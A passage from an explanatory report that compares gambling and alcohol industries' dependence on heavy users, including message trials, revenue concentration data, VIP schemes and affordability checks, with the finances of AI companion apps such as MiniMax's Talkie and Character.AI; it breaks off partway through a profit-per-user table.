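In August 2025, Spicer and colleagues asked 4,094 British gamblers to rate ten counter-industry messages from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The message rated best overall came from the Manchester campaign: "The main purpose of gambling companies is to maximise profit, generated through customer losses." It scored 5.14 for making people want to gamble less. Seven of the ten messages scored significantly above neutral on that question, and five did so for relevance to the participant. People with higher scores on the Problem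 Gambling Severity Index found all ten more relevant to themselves, but they were no more likely to say that the messages made them want to gamble less.

Small changes in wording affected how participants responded. Many strongly agreed that "Gambling products are designed to be addictive". But a similar message that began "People are not the problem" drew mostly negative comments, including some from gamblers who thought that people were the problem. Some participants also doubted that "Gambling companies make most of their money from people who lose it all", because companies have many more customers who spend little. The wording of that claim was open to doubt, since a company can take most of its money from a few heavy losers without their losing everything.

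Unexpectedly, participants who completed the PGSI after reading the messages had a lower average score (3.2) than those who completed it first (3.6). Spicer and colleagues suggest that the messages may have reduced self-blame. The PGSI covers the past 12 months, so the messages cannot have changed the gambling it measures, but they may have changed how participants described it. Such questionnaires may therefore be an unreliable way to judge a campaign.

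Evidence on behaviour comes mostly from other products. The American "Truth" campaign showed teenagers how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes to them. Between 1999 and 2002, smoking among American students fell from 25.3% to 18.0%, and Farrelly and colleagues (2005) attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign:

(25.3 − 18.0) × 0.22 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Torrance and colleagues (2025) tested a video explaining the tactics in betting advertisements, such as "free" bets with confusing conditions. Spicer and colleagues report that viewers knew more about the tactics and took up fewer free bets a month later. This is better evidence than a rating because it shows what people did after a delay, but taking up fewer free bets doesn't necessarily mean losing less money.

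Counter-industry messages therefore look promising, but critics of "gamble responsibly" would be unfair to accept them on weaker evidence than they demand for that slogan.

### Is weak wording the problem?

Defenders of responsible gambling can reply that these results show only that companies have used bad messages. An empty slogan like "gamble responsibly" was never likely to do much, but a well-written message might. *Applying Public Health Learnings to Safer Gambling Communications* (Wheeler, Colegate and Ginnis, 2023), a review for GambleAware, recommends that messages use plain language, suggest a specific action and keep a serious tone, and warns against making gambling look attractive. Elliot Ludvig, who worked on the test of "Take time to think", told Focus Gaming News that the message needed to be stronger.

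Good experimental evidence supports part of this reply. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers bet play money on a roulette game rigged to make them lose. Messages about a player's own spending reduced later bets, while generic warnings worked no better than a control message. The sample was small, but the result makes sense. Players learn nothing new from "gamble responsibly", but they may not have realised that they had spent £40.

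Other evidence suggests that better wording mainly helps with the first two hurdles. *The Case for Using Personally Relevant and Emotionally Stimulating Gambling Messages* describes a survey of 667 gamblers by Gainsbury and colleagues. Gamblers were more likely to remember messages that encouraged them to assess their own behaviour than purely informative ones, but both had only a small effect on how much they gambled. In Bokobza and colleagues' trial, adding a prompt to reflect made the normalising message easier to remember and got more people to click on the safety tools, but did not significantly increase their intention to act. When Rockloff and colleagues changed the wording, they found a difference in ratings but not in betting.

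The failure of "Take time to think" as a pop-up is only limited evidence that other pop-ups would fail. It appeared once, before play began, and contained nothing about the player. Bjørseth and colleagues left out messages shown only before play, so their findings concern a different kind of pop-up. It is quite possible that a pop-up would work if it interrupted play after half an hour and showed the player's losses.

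The reply seems right about slogans, but it does not seem to justify the usual practice. The more effective messages depend on timing and personal records, and they briefly stop the game, so they are more like a change to the product than a line at the bottom of an advertisement. A company can add that line without losing much revenue, but an interruption that works will cost it money. If companies keep choosing the weaker messages after researchers have shown them stronger ones, poor drafting becomes a less convincing explanation for why their messages are weak.

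A large trial on a real gambling site could largely settle whether these messages change behaviour. The company would randomly assign customers to no message, its usual slogan, or a pop-up that showed their own losses during play. Researchers would record how many customers noticed each message and what they intended to do, then compare deposits and losses over the next six months. They would also need to check whether customers had moved their gambling to another site, which one company's records would not show.

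Changes that require less effort from the gambler provide a useful comparison. *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game* (2022) found that slowing the game reduced spending. In a randomised experiment with real bettors, *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) found that people who opted out of betting companies' emails, texts and notifications placed fewer bets, spent less and reported fewer short-term harms than those who continued to receive them.

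## How much gambling and alcohol revenue comes from heavy users

A betting site would lose far more revenue if a message persuaded its heaviest gamblers to stop than if it persuaded its occasional ones. In Britain, 1% of online accounts supplied more than a third of the revenue of seven large gambling companies in 2018–19. Researchers know much less about how much of the industry's revenue comes from people harmed by gambling, and estimates from studies in different countries range from 15% to 65%.

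### How researchers measure concentration

The most direct measure of revenue concentration is the top share, the percentage of a company's revenue that comes from its highest-spending 1%, 10% or 20% of customers. According to the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb in marketing, the top 20% of customers bring in 80% of sales.

The Gini coefficient reduces the whole distribution to one number, from 0 when all customers spend the same towards 1 when a single customer spends everything. If customers fall into two groups, and everybody within a group spends the same amount, the Gini equals the heavier group's share of revenue minus its share of customers. For a company where 20% of customers supply 80% of revenue:

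Gini = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

A company where 1% of customers supply 61% of revenue also has a Gini of 0.60, although it depends on far fewer people. The coefficient also ignores how much people spend. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) points out that the Gini is 0 whether 1,000 customers each spend £2 a week or £200. A regulator would have much more reason to worry about the people spending £200.

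The share of revenue that comes from heavy users is harder to calculate for gambling because some customers finish ahead. Suppose a site's losing customers lose a total of $120, $100 of it from the top fifth of customers, while its winners take home $30. The site earns $90, so the top fifth have supplied 111% of its revenue. Deng, Lesch and Clark (2021) give this example in *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling* and avoid the problem by counting winners' losses as zero. Forrest and McHale instead rank customers by how much they stake. They argue that a heavy gambler who gets lucky this year is still valuable to the company, which can expect to win the money back later.

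Heavy users' share of losses also depends on the length of the period measured. Deng and colleagues studied about 30,900 customers of the online casino run by British Columbia's public lottery corporation. The top fifth of customers accounted for about 81% of net losses in any single month and 90% over a full year.

Revenue can look more concentrated over a year than over a month, even if nobody gambles any differently. In a hypothetical month, 20 regulars each lose £400 on a site and 80 visitors each lose £25. The regulars make up 20% of the month's customers and supply 80% of its revenue. If the regulars stay all year while 80 new visitors replace the old ones each month, the regulars still supply 80% of the revenue but make up only about 2% of the year's 980 customers.

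The Canadian casino's records show a milder version of this. About 80% of the top fifth were still returning after a year, compared with about 60% of the others, and new customers kept arriving. When Deng and colleagues followed only people who gambled in the first month, the top fifth's share stayed at about 81% however long the period. One-month figures therefore can't be compared with one-year figures.

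### What account records show

Forrest and McHale obtained a year of transactions, up to June 2019, from 139,152 accounts at seven British companies. These companies had 85.5% of the country's online betting market and 37.5% of its online gaming market, which covers slots, casino games and bingo. The table shows how much of their revenue came from the customers who staked the most:

| Customers, ranked by amount staked | All online gambling | Betting | Gaming |
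|--|--|--|--|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% |

The top 10% supplied 79% of all revenue, and the bottom half supplied about 0.5%.

Betting and gaming look almost identical on these measures, and their Gini coefficients are close too (0.87 and 0.88). But a customer had to stake about £117,000 in the year to reach the top 1% in gaming, compared with about £30,000 in betting. The companies kept 8.7% of betting stakes and 4.2% of gaming stakes on average. At those rates, a customer who just reached the top 1% would have lost about £2,700 on betting or £4,900 on gaming.

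The top fifth is too broad a group to count as heavy users. A customer could enter it by staking £1,389 in a year, and many of its members lost only about £100. The top 1% is more informative. Based on the study's averages, these customers lost roughly £10,000 each, but a few very large losses raise that figure, so a typical member lost less. For comparison, the median British household had £29,400 a year to spend after tax.

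These figures count accounts instead of people. A heavy gambler who uses four sites appears as four lighter gamblers, so the figures may understate how much the industry depends on its heaviest gamblers. The figures also predate Britain's tighter rules on high-spending customers.

The newest American figures come from Auer and Griffiths, in *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players*, who analysed everyone who gambled on 15 websites in October 2025. The sample contained 926,086 people in six countries, including 361,891 in the United States:

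| Country | Share of money bet by the top 10% | Share of money bet by the top 20% | Gini |
|--|--|--|--|
| United States | 88% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Canada (Ontario) | 85% | 94% | 0.91 |
| Spain | 78% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Great Britain | 73% | 88% | 0.84 |
| Germany | 68% | 86% | 0.81 |
| Netherlands | 61% | 79% | 0.76 |

These are shares of money bet, which can differ a lot from shares of revenue. In Forrest and McHale's data, the top 1% placed 57.7% of the stakes but supplied 37.4% of the revenue, because heavier gamblers lost less of each pound they staked. Auer and Griffiths could conclude little from the American losses because a few players had won enormous sums that month, one of them more than €11 million. But data from a single month tend to understate concentration. So the American figure of 95% cannot show that American companies depend more on heavy users than the British companies did.

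Concentration was lowest in the Netherlands and Germany, which limit how much people can deposit each month. Auer and Griffiths suggest that strict regulation explains this. A deposit cap should reduce the biggest bets, but the sample covered only a few sites in each country and was not random, so other differences between the sites may have contributed.

### Ordinary companies depend on their best customers too

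Businesses normally get most of their revenue from a minority of their customers. Forrest and McHale cite McCarthy and Winer's (2019) study of 339 American companies, in which the highest-spending fifth of customers supplied 67% of revenue on average. Online gambling revenue is more concentrated, with the top fifth supplying about 90%.

Even so, concentrated revenue is weak evidence of harm on its own. A garden centre may earn most of its money from a few keen gardeners who are happy with what they buy. Critics who fault a gambling company for depending on its heaviest customers have to show that something is wrong with those customers' spending, for instance that they can't afford it or have lost control of it.

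The consultancy Regulus Partners made a similar point in SBC News (2020). It argued that rich people spend more on most things, and noted that the top 5% of British taxpayers pay 49% of income tax. But governments design income tax to take a larger share from high earners, so it is an odd standard for judging a betting site. By Regulus's own figures, the top 3% of earners received only 12.5% of earned income.

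Differences in income also explain little of the pattern in casino games and slots. The University of Liverpool, summarising the British account data, reports that 25% of gaming losses came from the most deprived fifth of areas and 15% from the least deprived fifth. Betting losses varied less between areas. Some people in poor areas are well off, but if wealthy enthusiasts provided most gaming revenue, the least deprived areas would probably have the larger share of losses.

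### How many heavy gamblers are harmed?

Three studies compared heavy gamblers with other gamblers on some sign of harm. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes the Finnish one, and Deng and colleagues describe the other two:

| Study | Heavy gamblers | Sign of harm | Heavy gamblers with it | Other gamblers with it |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Finnish survey | Top 4.2% by spending | Problem gambling | 29% | About 1.6% |
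| British Columbia's online casino | Top 20% by losses | A record of self-exclusion | 16% | 6% |
| The European site bwin | The small group supplying 80% of revenue | Disordered gambling on a short questionnaire | 53% | 26% |

The 1.6% is calculated from the other Finnish figures. In all three studies, heavy gamblers were more likely to be harmed, but many showed no sign of harm. In Finland, 71% of the top spenders were not problem gamblers, and more than half of the problem gamblers were not among the top spenders.

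The 16% may be too low, because self-exclusion records miss people with gambling problems who never asked to be barred. The bwin figures are probably too high, because only 2% of invited customers answered the questionnaire, and people worried about their gambling may have been more likely to reply.

Forrest and McHale also cite an Australian estimate that only 7–12% of people who gamble above recommended limits experience harm. Those limits are fairly low, so the estimate is weak evidence about harm among the top 1%. But it is a good reason not to describe everybody in the top 10% or 20% as a victim.

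### How much revenue comes from problem gamblers

Even a small group can supply a lot of revenue if its members spend enough. Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers*, explain that the revenue share depends on two things:

revenue share from problem gamblers = their share of all gamblers × (their average spending ÷ the average for all gamblers)

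If 3% of gamblers are problem gamblers and they spend ten times the average for all gamblers, they supply 3% × 10 = 30% of revenue. If they instead spend ten times the average for the other gamblers, their share is 30 ÷ (30 + 97), or about 24%.

Fiedler and colleagues applied this to national and regional surveys. They counted anybody who scored 3 or more on the PGSI, which includes people at moderate risk as well as problem gamblers. The table shows this group's share of the players of each game and of the money spent on it:

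| Game | France: share of players | France: share of spending | Québec: share of players | Québec: share of spending |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Sports betting | 19.2% | 58.5% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Poker | 18.6% | 63.3% | 8.0% | 43.6% |
| Casino table games | 15.9% | 76.1% | 8.3% | 44.1% |
| Slot machines | 9.9% | 41.0% | 8.7% | 76.3% |
| Lotteries | 4.7% | 24.2% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| All gambling | 4.8% | 40.2% | 2.7% | 30.6% |

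A game's revenue can depend on this group because the group is large or because each member spends heavily. In French sports betting, nearly a fifth of players scored 3 or more, and they spent about three times the average. On Québec's slot machines, fewer than a tenth of players scored that high, but they spent almost nine times the average. Reducing the number of people who develop problems might help more in the French case, and limiting how much each person can lose might help more in Québec.

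Fiedler and colleagues also found that games with a higher Gini tended to get more of their revenue from people scoring 3 or more (a correlation of 0.73 across 12 combinations of game and place). They conclude that problem gambling causes the concentration, and suggest that regulators use the Gini as a warning sign. But their own figures suggest that problem gambling causes only a little of the concentration, and that spending would be very unequal even if nobody had a problem. The Gini was 0.80 among French gamblers who scored below 3, compared with 0.84 among all French gamblers. In Québec, the equivalent figures were 0.75 and 0.80.

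Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, used the same method on British adults who bet on sports at least monthly. They surveyed 3,865 people about the three months before the pandemic, and analysed answers from 2,980 of them about August to October 2020. The Gini coefficient for all gambling was 0.84 in the first survey and 0.82 in the second. It was above 0.70 for most activities. In the first survey, it ranged from 0.60 for lotteries to 0.96 for online casinos.

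People who scored 3 or more made up 13–14% of these bettors. They accounted for 28.5% of spending in the first survey and 43.5% in the second. Those who scored 0 accounted for 40% and 44%. The large share from people who reported no problems supports the industry's claim that many good customers enjoy betting. But companies would also find it hard to replace the revenue from bettors who scored above 0.

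### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of problem gamblers' share of gambling revenue range from 15% in a 1999 American study to 65% in Puerto Rico in 1998. Part of this range reflects real differences between places, because they allow different games and the share varies by game. *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* reports a study for the state of Connecticut, where people with a severe gambling addiction supply 12.4% of lottery revenue and 51% of sports betting revenue.

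The share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers also depends heavily on how they are defined. In a French survey, people who scored 3 or more supplied 40.2% of spending, but those who scored 8 or more, the usual threshold for problem gambling, supplied 16.6%. A critic of the industry could accurately cite the first figure, and a defender could accurately cite the second.

Survey questions also vary. The French survey asked people how much money they took out of their pockets, not counting winnings. A German survey asked how much people had won or lost over the past year. The British sports bettors probably reported their stakes rather than their losses. For most games, an earlier British study counted any monthly spending above £501 as £501, which would understate what the heaviest gamblers spend.

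People also remember their gambling badly. Forrest and McHale cite a test in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site reported how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the figure in the site's records. If problem gamblers' errors are larger than other people's, or in a different direction, their estimated share of revenue will be wrong even in a large survey.

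Finally, a few people can change the result. In Wardle and colleagues' first survey, bettors who scored 3 or more accounted for 93% of spending at online casinos. But one person reported spending at least £100,000, which was over 40% of the total for all 403 online casino players. Excluding such a person would also be a mistake, because gambling companies do have customers like that.

The best evidence would combine accurate account records with a questionnaire about harm for a large, representative group of customers. Companies have the records, but few have shared them with researchers. Wardle and colleagues report that the Gambling Commission has asked companies to estimate their revenue from people with gambling problems, but the answers are confidential. In reply to a freedom of information request (*Casino revenue from problem gamblers*), the Commission said it held no such figure for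 any type of gambling.

### Revenue from drinking above the guidelines

Alcohol companies also depend on heavy users. The main English estimate comes from *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues, 2018), which combined two national surveys from 2013 and 2014, one on health and one on household spending, covering almost 27,000 people in total. It used them to estimate how much people at each level of drinking consumed and what they paid. It then modelled how sales would change if everybody kept to the British guideline of 14 units a week, or about six pints of beer.

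Recovery Research Institute's *What would alcohol sales look like* gives the results for each group of drinkers:

| Group | Share of adults | Share of alcohol drunk | Share of revenue |
|--|--|--|--|
| Moderate (up to 14 units a week) | 59% | 23% | 32% |
| Hazardous | 21% | 48% | 45% |
| Harmful (the heaviest drinkers) | 4% | 30% | 23% |

A quarter of all adults, including non-drinkers in the total, drank above the guideline, and they accounted for 68% of alcohol revenue. Their share of revenue was highest for beer (77%) and lowest for spirits (50%).

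The heaviest drinkers account for a smaller share of alcohol revenue than of alcohol consumption because they buy cheaper drinks. The figures imply that they paid about 55% as much per unit as moderate drinkers. Heavy gamblers similarly lose a smaller share of what they stake. Measuring only how much people drink or stake would therefore exaggerate how much companies in both industries depend on heavy users for revenue.

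If everybody kept to the guideline, sales revenue would fall by 38%, or £13 billion. The fall is smaller than 68% because people who now drink too much would still buy up to 14 units a week. To make up the loss, companies would have to charge on average £2.64 more for a pint in a pub, or £12.25 more for a bottle of spirits in a shop. The model is not a forecast, since some people who drank less would probably buy better drinks.

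The categories are also based on how much people drink, not on whether drinking has harmed them. Somebody who drinks 16 units a week counts towards the 68% but may never be harmed. The 23% from the heaviest drinkers is a better guide to revenue from people who are likely to be harmed, though still a rough one. Drinking surveys, like gambling surveys, rely on people's own reports.

Figures from other countries mostly describe how much people drink. Fiedler and colleagues cite a 2004 Canadian survey in which the heaviest-drinking fifth accounted for 72% of consumption. An Australian campaigner interviewed for *‘A recipe for cultural disaster!’*, a study of a planned alcohol megastore, put the top fifth's share at 75% and the top tenth's at 50%. Heavy drinkers' share of revenue may be lower than their share of consumption because, at least in England, they tend to buy cheaper alcohol.

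These figures give reason to doubt "drink responsibly" campaigns. In *Alcohol Consumption Within Guideline Levels Could Mean a 38% Drop in Revenue*, the doctors Jarratt Pytell and Darius Rastegar argue that the industry has a significant conflict of interest in promoting responsible drinking. Bhattacharya went further in comments reported by WARC, suggesting that many drinks companies resist alcohol policies because they realise a large fall in harmful drinking would be "financially ruinous". His study supports the financial claim but contains no evidence about what executives realise.

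The industry usually answers that policy should target only people who drink too much. *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations* quotes the Wine and Spirit Trade Association, which objected that a minimum price hits all drinkers, however responsible, and that the heaviest drinkers respond least to price. The association was right that heavy drinking responds less to price than drinking in general, but it does respond, and Scotland's minimum price appears to have saved lives. The argument for targeting is also hard to reconcile with the revenue figures, because a targeted policy that worked would reduce sales to the industry's most valuable customers.

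Alcohol companies could replace some of the revenue from heavy drinking by persuading moderate drinkers to pay for premium brands. Forrest and McHale point out that gambling companies can't easily do this, because a bet on a football match at given odds is the same product everywhere.

### Did companies seek out heavy users?

Gambling companies openly identified their highest-spending customers and encouraged them to spend more through VIP schemes, which offer bonuses, gifts and personal contact. This is better evidence of intent than simply having heavy users, because a company may end up with them without trying to attract them.

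In January 2020 the *Guardian* published figures from a Gambling Commission report on nine unnamed companies. At one of them, the 2% of customers classed as VIPs supplied 83% of deposits, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. The report estimated that 8% of about 47,000 VIPs, or about 3,760 people, were likely to be problem gamblers.

Regulus Partners doubted the 83%, which did not appear in the newspaper's own graph, and calculated that the top 3% of customers supplied 34% of deposits on average. It also objected to comparing VIPs with the general public, most of whom rarely gamble. Problem gamblers made up 8.5% of people who played online casino games, almost the same share as among VIPs, and 3.7% of online sports bettors.

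VIPs seem to have been no more likely to be problem gamblers than other online casino players, although only a small sample of them had taken the test. But a VIP scheme gives people a reason to gamble more, and on these figures about one in 12 VIPs already had a serious problem.

The two percentages also show how far apart heavy and harmed can be. Suppose that 8% of the VIPs at the most extreme company were problem gamblers, and that they deposited as much as its other VIPs:

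83% × 8% = 6.6% of deposits

The company would then depend almost entirely on heavy users, but only about 7% of its deposits would come from VIPs who were problem gamblers. The true share could be much higher if problem gamblers deposited more than other VIPs, and the 7% leaves out everyone at moderate risk.

Enforcement cases are more damaging to the companies. Between 2017 and March 2023, British gambling companies received penalties totalling £188 million, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. The *Guardian* reported that seven out of ten penalties involved VIP customers, and Regulus called this a fair point. A company that courts its biggest losers without asking whether they can afford the losses is not just serving enthusiasts. But these cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how most VIPs were faring.

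Britain tightened its rules on VIP schemes in 2020. Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring* gives the number of members before and after:

| Period | Companies reporting | VIP customers | Largest scheme |
|--|--|--|--|
| Before the new rules | 22 | 42,349 | 22,000 |
| After the new rules, 2021 | 18 | 1,711 | 529 |
| 2023–24 | 18 | 1,616 | 333 |

Membership of VIP schemes fell by 96%, although most companies that had a scheme kept one. A senior executive is now accountable for each scheme, according to SBC News (2025). In 2023–24, VIP schemes supplied 3% of revenue at the 12 companies that gave figures. All three companies that got more than 10% of their revenue this way ran land-based casinos, and at one of them the share was 30%. VIP revenue at the four land-based casino companies grew from £19 million to £52 million in two years, while at the eight online companies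 it fell from £16 million to £11 million. The Gambling Commission notes that such growth is not evidence of wrongdoing.

The fall in membership doesn't prove that heavy gamblers lost less, because a company can remove somebody from its VIP list and still take their bets. To find out whether the rules helped, researchers would need to compare former VIPs' losses before and after they left the schemes, across all the sites they used.

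Some alcohol companies have also sought out heavy users. *Recruiting the “Heavy-Using Loyalists of Tomorrow”* examines case studies that advertising agencies wrote about their own campaigns. In one, the agency explained that for Miller Lite to become a large, profitable brand, "we had to attract these young heavy drinkers". Another divided Stella Artois drinkers into three types, including "Headbangers", who valued the beer's strength. Agencies write such case studies to show off successful work, and some of these date from 1981, so they may not represent the industry today. Still, the case studies are hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that advertising does not promote harmful drinking.

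### Affordability checks

If most heavy gamblers can afford their losses, companies should lose little revenue from a rule that makes them check whether customers can afford to gamble. The British government proposed such a rule in its 2023 plan for gambling reform. Companies would have to check in detail the finances of anyone who lost £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. Unlike a fixed limit on losses, these checks would in principle let a surgeon who can afford to lose £12,000 a year keep gambling, while stopping a shopkeeper who borrows to gamble.

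The horse racing industry had a particular reason to worry, because bookmakers pay it about 10% of their net revenue from bets on British races. Forrest and McHale found that the top 1% of racing bettors, about 60,000 people, lost an average of £4,199 each and supplied 52% of the online companies' revenue from racing. According to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers* (2024), the *Racing Post* said the checks had been intrusive, and its campaign against them led to a debate in Parliament. The Gambling Commission disputed that the checks had been intrusive.

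Gambling companies and the racing industry may resist the checks because they expect many of their best customers to fail. Or they may expect customers who could easily pass to stop betting or move to an illegal site rather than show a bookmaker their bank statements. Either would cost them money, but only the first would mean that the gambling industry depends on people who can't afford to gamble as they do. Forrest and McHale take both risks seriously. They expect many heavy gamblers to prove "healthy and wealthy", but also think that rigorous checks would eliminate a high proportion of the regulated industry's income.

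### What happened to revenue after restrictions

British companies have already lost some of this income. In a 2023 speech that Forrest and McHale cite, the head of the Gambling Commission said the number of customers losing more than £500 a month had fallen by 8%. One large company said the share of its income from high-spending customers had dropped from 19% to 5% in three years, though its definition of "high-spending" is unclear. The largest online companies reported that their revenue had fallen by about 16%, even though active accounts and bets had increased.

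The commission attributed the fall to companies withdrawing from risky customers. The end of pandemic lockdowns may have contributed, since people could go out again. But there were more customers and less money, as one would expect if a few heavy gamblers had left or cut down. Several companies say they will now grow by attracting recreational players. That will be difficult, because the lighter half of their customers supplied only about 0.5% of revenue in 2018–19.

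When a company loses revenue, its customers may be gambling elsewhere rather than gambling less. Four of the companies the Gambling Commission asked about VIP schemes said some customers had moved elsewhere, possibly to illegal sites, although they did not blame the VIP rules alone. Swedish trade groups make a similar claim about big spenders in Sweden. Industry bodies have an interest in saying this, and illegal sites don't publish accounts, so the size of the shift is hard to check.

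Finland offers some evidence that gamblers do not always go elsewhere when gambling is restricted. Auer and Griffiths cite a study of the state gambling monopoly between 2019 and 2022, when it made gambling less available and required customers to set limits in advance. Gambling at physical venues fell, and the monopoly's online gambling did not rise to make up for it. This suggests that compulsory limits can reduce gambling, although defenders of informed choice had warned that they might backfire. However, the study covered only the monopoly's own customers and could not measure their bets on foreign sites.

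The results of affordability checks could settle part of the argument about who the heaviest gamblers are. Companies could report how many of their top 1% passed, failed or refused to take part, and how much revenue came from each group. If most passed, the industry could fairly say that it depends mainly on people like the surgeon. If many failed, that would mean it depends on people like the shopkeeper, and if many refused, the question would remain open.

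## What AI companion companies earn, and from whom

Researchers have had a year of individual account records for British gambling, but only company totals are public for AI companions. The best of these totals come from MiniMax, which runs Talkie and Xingye and had to describe its revenue before selling shares in Hong Kong, and Character.AI, which had to explain its finances to a bankruptcy court. Neither company earned much from the average user. Most of MiniMax's companion revenue came from advertisers, and Character.AI spent more on computing alone than it took in.

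### Talkie and Xingye

The draft prospectus that MiniMax filed before its stock market listing in January 2026 separates Talkie and Xingye from the company's video, audio and business products. The table compares the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. The last two rows come from dividing the figures above them:

| | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|--|--|--|
| Advertising | $9.90 million (73%) | $11.19 million (60%) |
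| Subscriptions | $2.92 million (22%) | $6.60 million (35%) |
| Top-ups (credits bought inside the app) | $0.71 million (5%) | $0.96 million (5%) |
| Total revenue | $13.53 million | $18.75 million |
| Average monthly users | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| People who paid at least once | 0.49 million | 1.39 million |
| Advertising revenue per monthly user | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Subscriptions and top-ups per payer | $7.42 | $5.44 |

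The average payer in 2025 therefore spent about $5.40 in nine months, or 60 cents a month. By comparison, the top 1% of British online gamblers lost roughly £10,000 each in a year. An average reveals little about the biggest spenders, but so many small payments don't look much like a casino's revenue.

MiniMax's dependence on advertising fits the gambling pattern better. It records most of its advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, and expects the income to keep contributing as its "user base and engagement levels expand". It therefore has a reason to want people to open the app more often and stay longer. But advertising revenue rose by only 13% between the two periods, while monthly users rose by 62%. The new users may have lived in countries where advertisements sell cheaply, or they may have used the app less. MiniMax's totals do not include hours of use,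 so it is unclear from them how closely advertising revenue follows time spent in the app.

Subscription revenue more than doubled, and its share of the total rose from 22% to 35%. If this continues, the business will depend less on advertising and more on flat fees. Top-ups, the most casino-like source, made up only 5% of revenue in both periods, though in-app currencies can also be dark patterns.

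MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* puts the company's revenue for that year at $79.0 million, including $53.1 million from its consumer apps. The report's review of results does not give separate figures for the companion apps, Talkie and Xingye. It attributes the growth in app revenue to "higher user engagement and increased user willingness to pay", along with the progress of products such as Hailuo AI, which makes videos. Hailuo was already earning nearly as much as Talkie and Xingye by September 2025, so the companion apps' share of the $53.1 million is hard to estimate.

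The prospectus also shows that inference, the computing needed to run a finished model for users, made up more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales. Cost of sales was 76.7% of the company's total revenue in the first nine months of 2025, down from 97.4% a year earlier. At the same proportion, the cost of sales for Talkie and Xingye would have been about $14.4 million, more than the $11.2 million they earned from advertising. The true figure may be lower, because generating text usually takes much less computing than generating video.

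### Character.AI's losses

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, covers in detail. The computing costs below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays the news site 404 Media's reporting on the same declaration:

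| Period | Computing cost per month | Monthly revenue |
|--|--|--|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | $2.8 million from all sources in December |
| January–August 2026 | About $7.0 million ($56.1 million in all) | $5.3 million from all sources in August |

Computing therefore cost about $166 million in 2024 and $120 million in 2025. The company's monthly revenue reached a record in August 2026, with about $2.8 million from subscriptions, also a record, and $2.5 million from advertising. It was still losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

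Lawsuits and regulators added to Character.ai's costs. But the company told the bankruptcy court that its business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Its advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to nearly half of its $5.3 million total revenue in August 2026, so it was becoming more dependent on advertisers while MiniMax was becoming less so. Subscriptions made up the rest of the August total, so either in-app purchases brought in very little or the company counted them as subscriptions.

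Character.AI also tried to make each conversation cheaper by moving to less expensive chips and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. It also imposed tighter limits on use, according to Landymore (2026), in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*. An online casino would have no financial reason to limit its customers' spins, so these limits are evidence against the simplest version of the gambling comparison, in which the company always gains from more use. They don't prove that the company was concerned for users, since limits can also help sell subscriptions if subscribers are allowed more use.

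By early December 2026, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up in November, had won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that about $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with some legal claims, for $20 million.

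The court still has to approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, backs the buyer. Attorneys general from 42 states had moved to block the sale over children's privacy. The company says the buyer will not get under-18s' accounts or data.

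### When a heavy user is profitable

Computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, so whether heavy users are worth having depends on what else rises with use. A simple model for one month is:

profit per user = fee + (hourly advertising and purchases − hourly computing cost) × hours

If advertisements and purchases bring in more per hour of chat than computing costs, a company's profit rises the longer users chat, as a casino's does the longer they gamble. Otherwise, each hour reduces profit, and the company relies on subscription fees to cover the difference.

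Character.AI's figures allow a rough estimate of what an hour of chat costs and earns. Adams put its monthly users at about 12 million and the average time active users spend on it at about 120 minutes a day. If all 12 million used it every day, they would chat for 720 million hours a month, and each hour would cost about 1 cent in computing. Many probably don't use it every day. If a third of them used it on a typical day, an hour would cost about 3 cents and bring in about 1 cent from advertising.

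The table starts from those two numbers and then varies them. It is only an illustration, and the $10 fee is invented. The last row shows the house's expected takings from somebody who bets $1 a minute on European roulette:

| Customer | 5 hours a month | 60 hours a month | 240 hours a month |
|--|--|--|--|
| Free user, advertising brings 1 cent an hour | −$0.10 | −$1.20 | −$4.80 |
| Free user, advertising brings 4 cents an hour | $0.05 | $0.60 | $2.40 |
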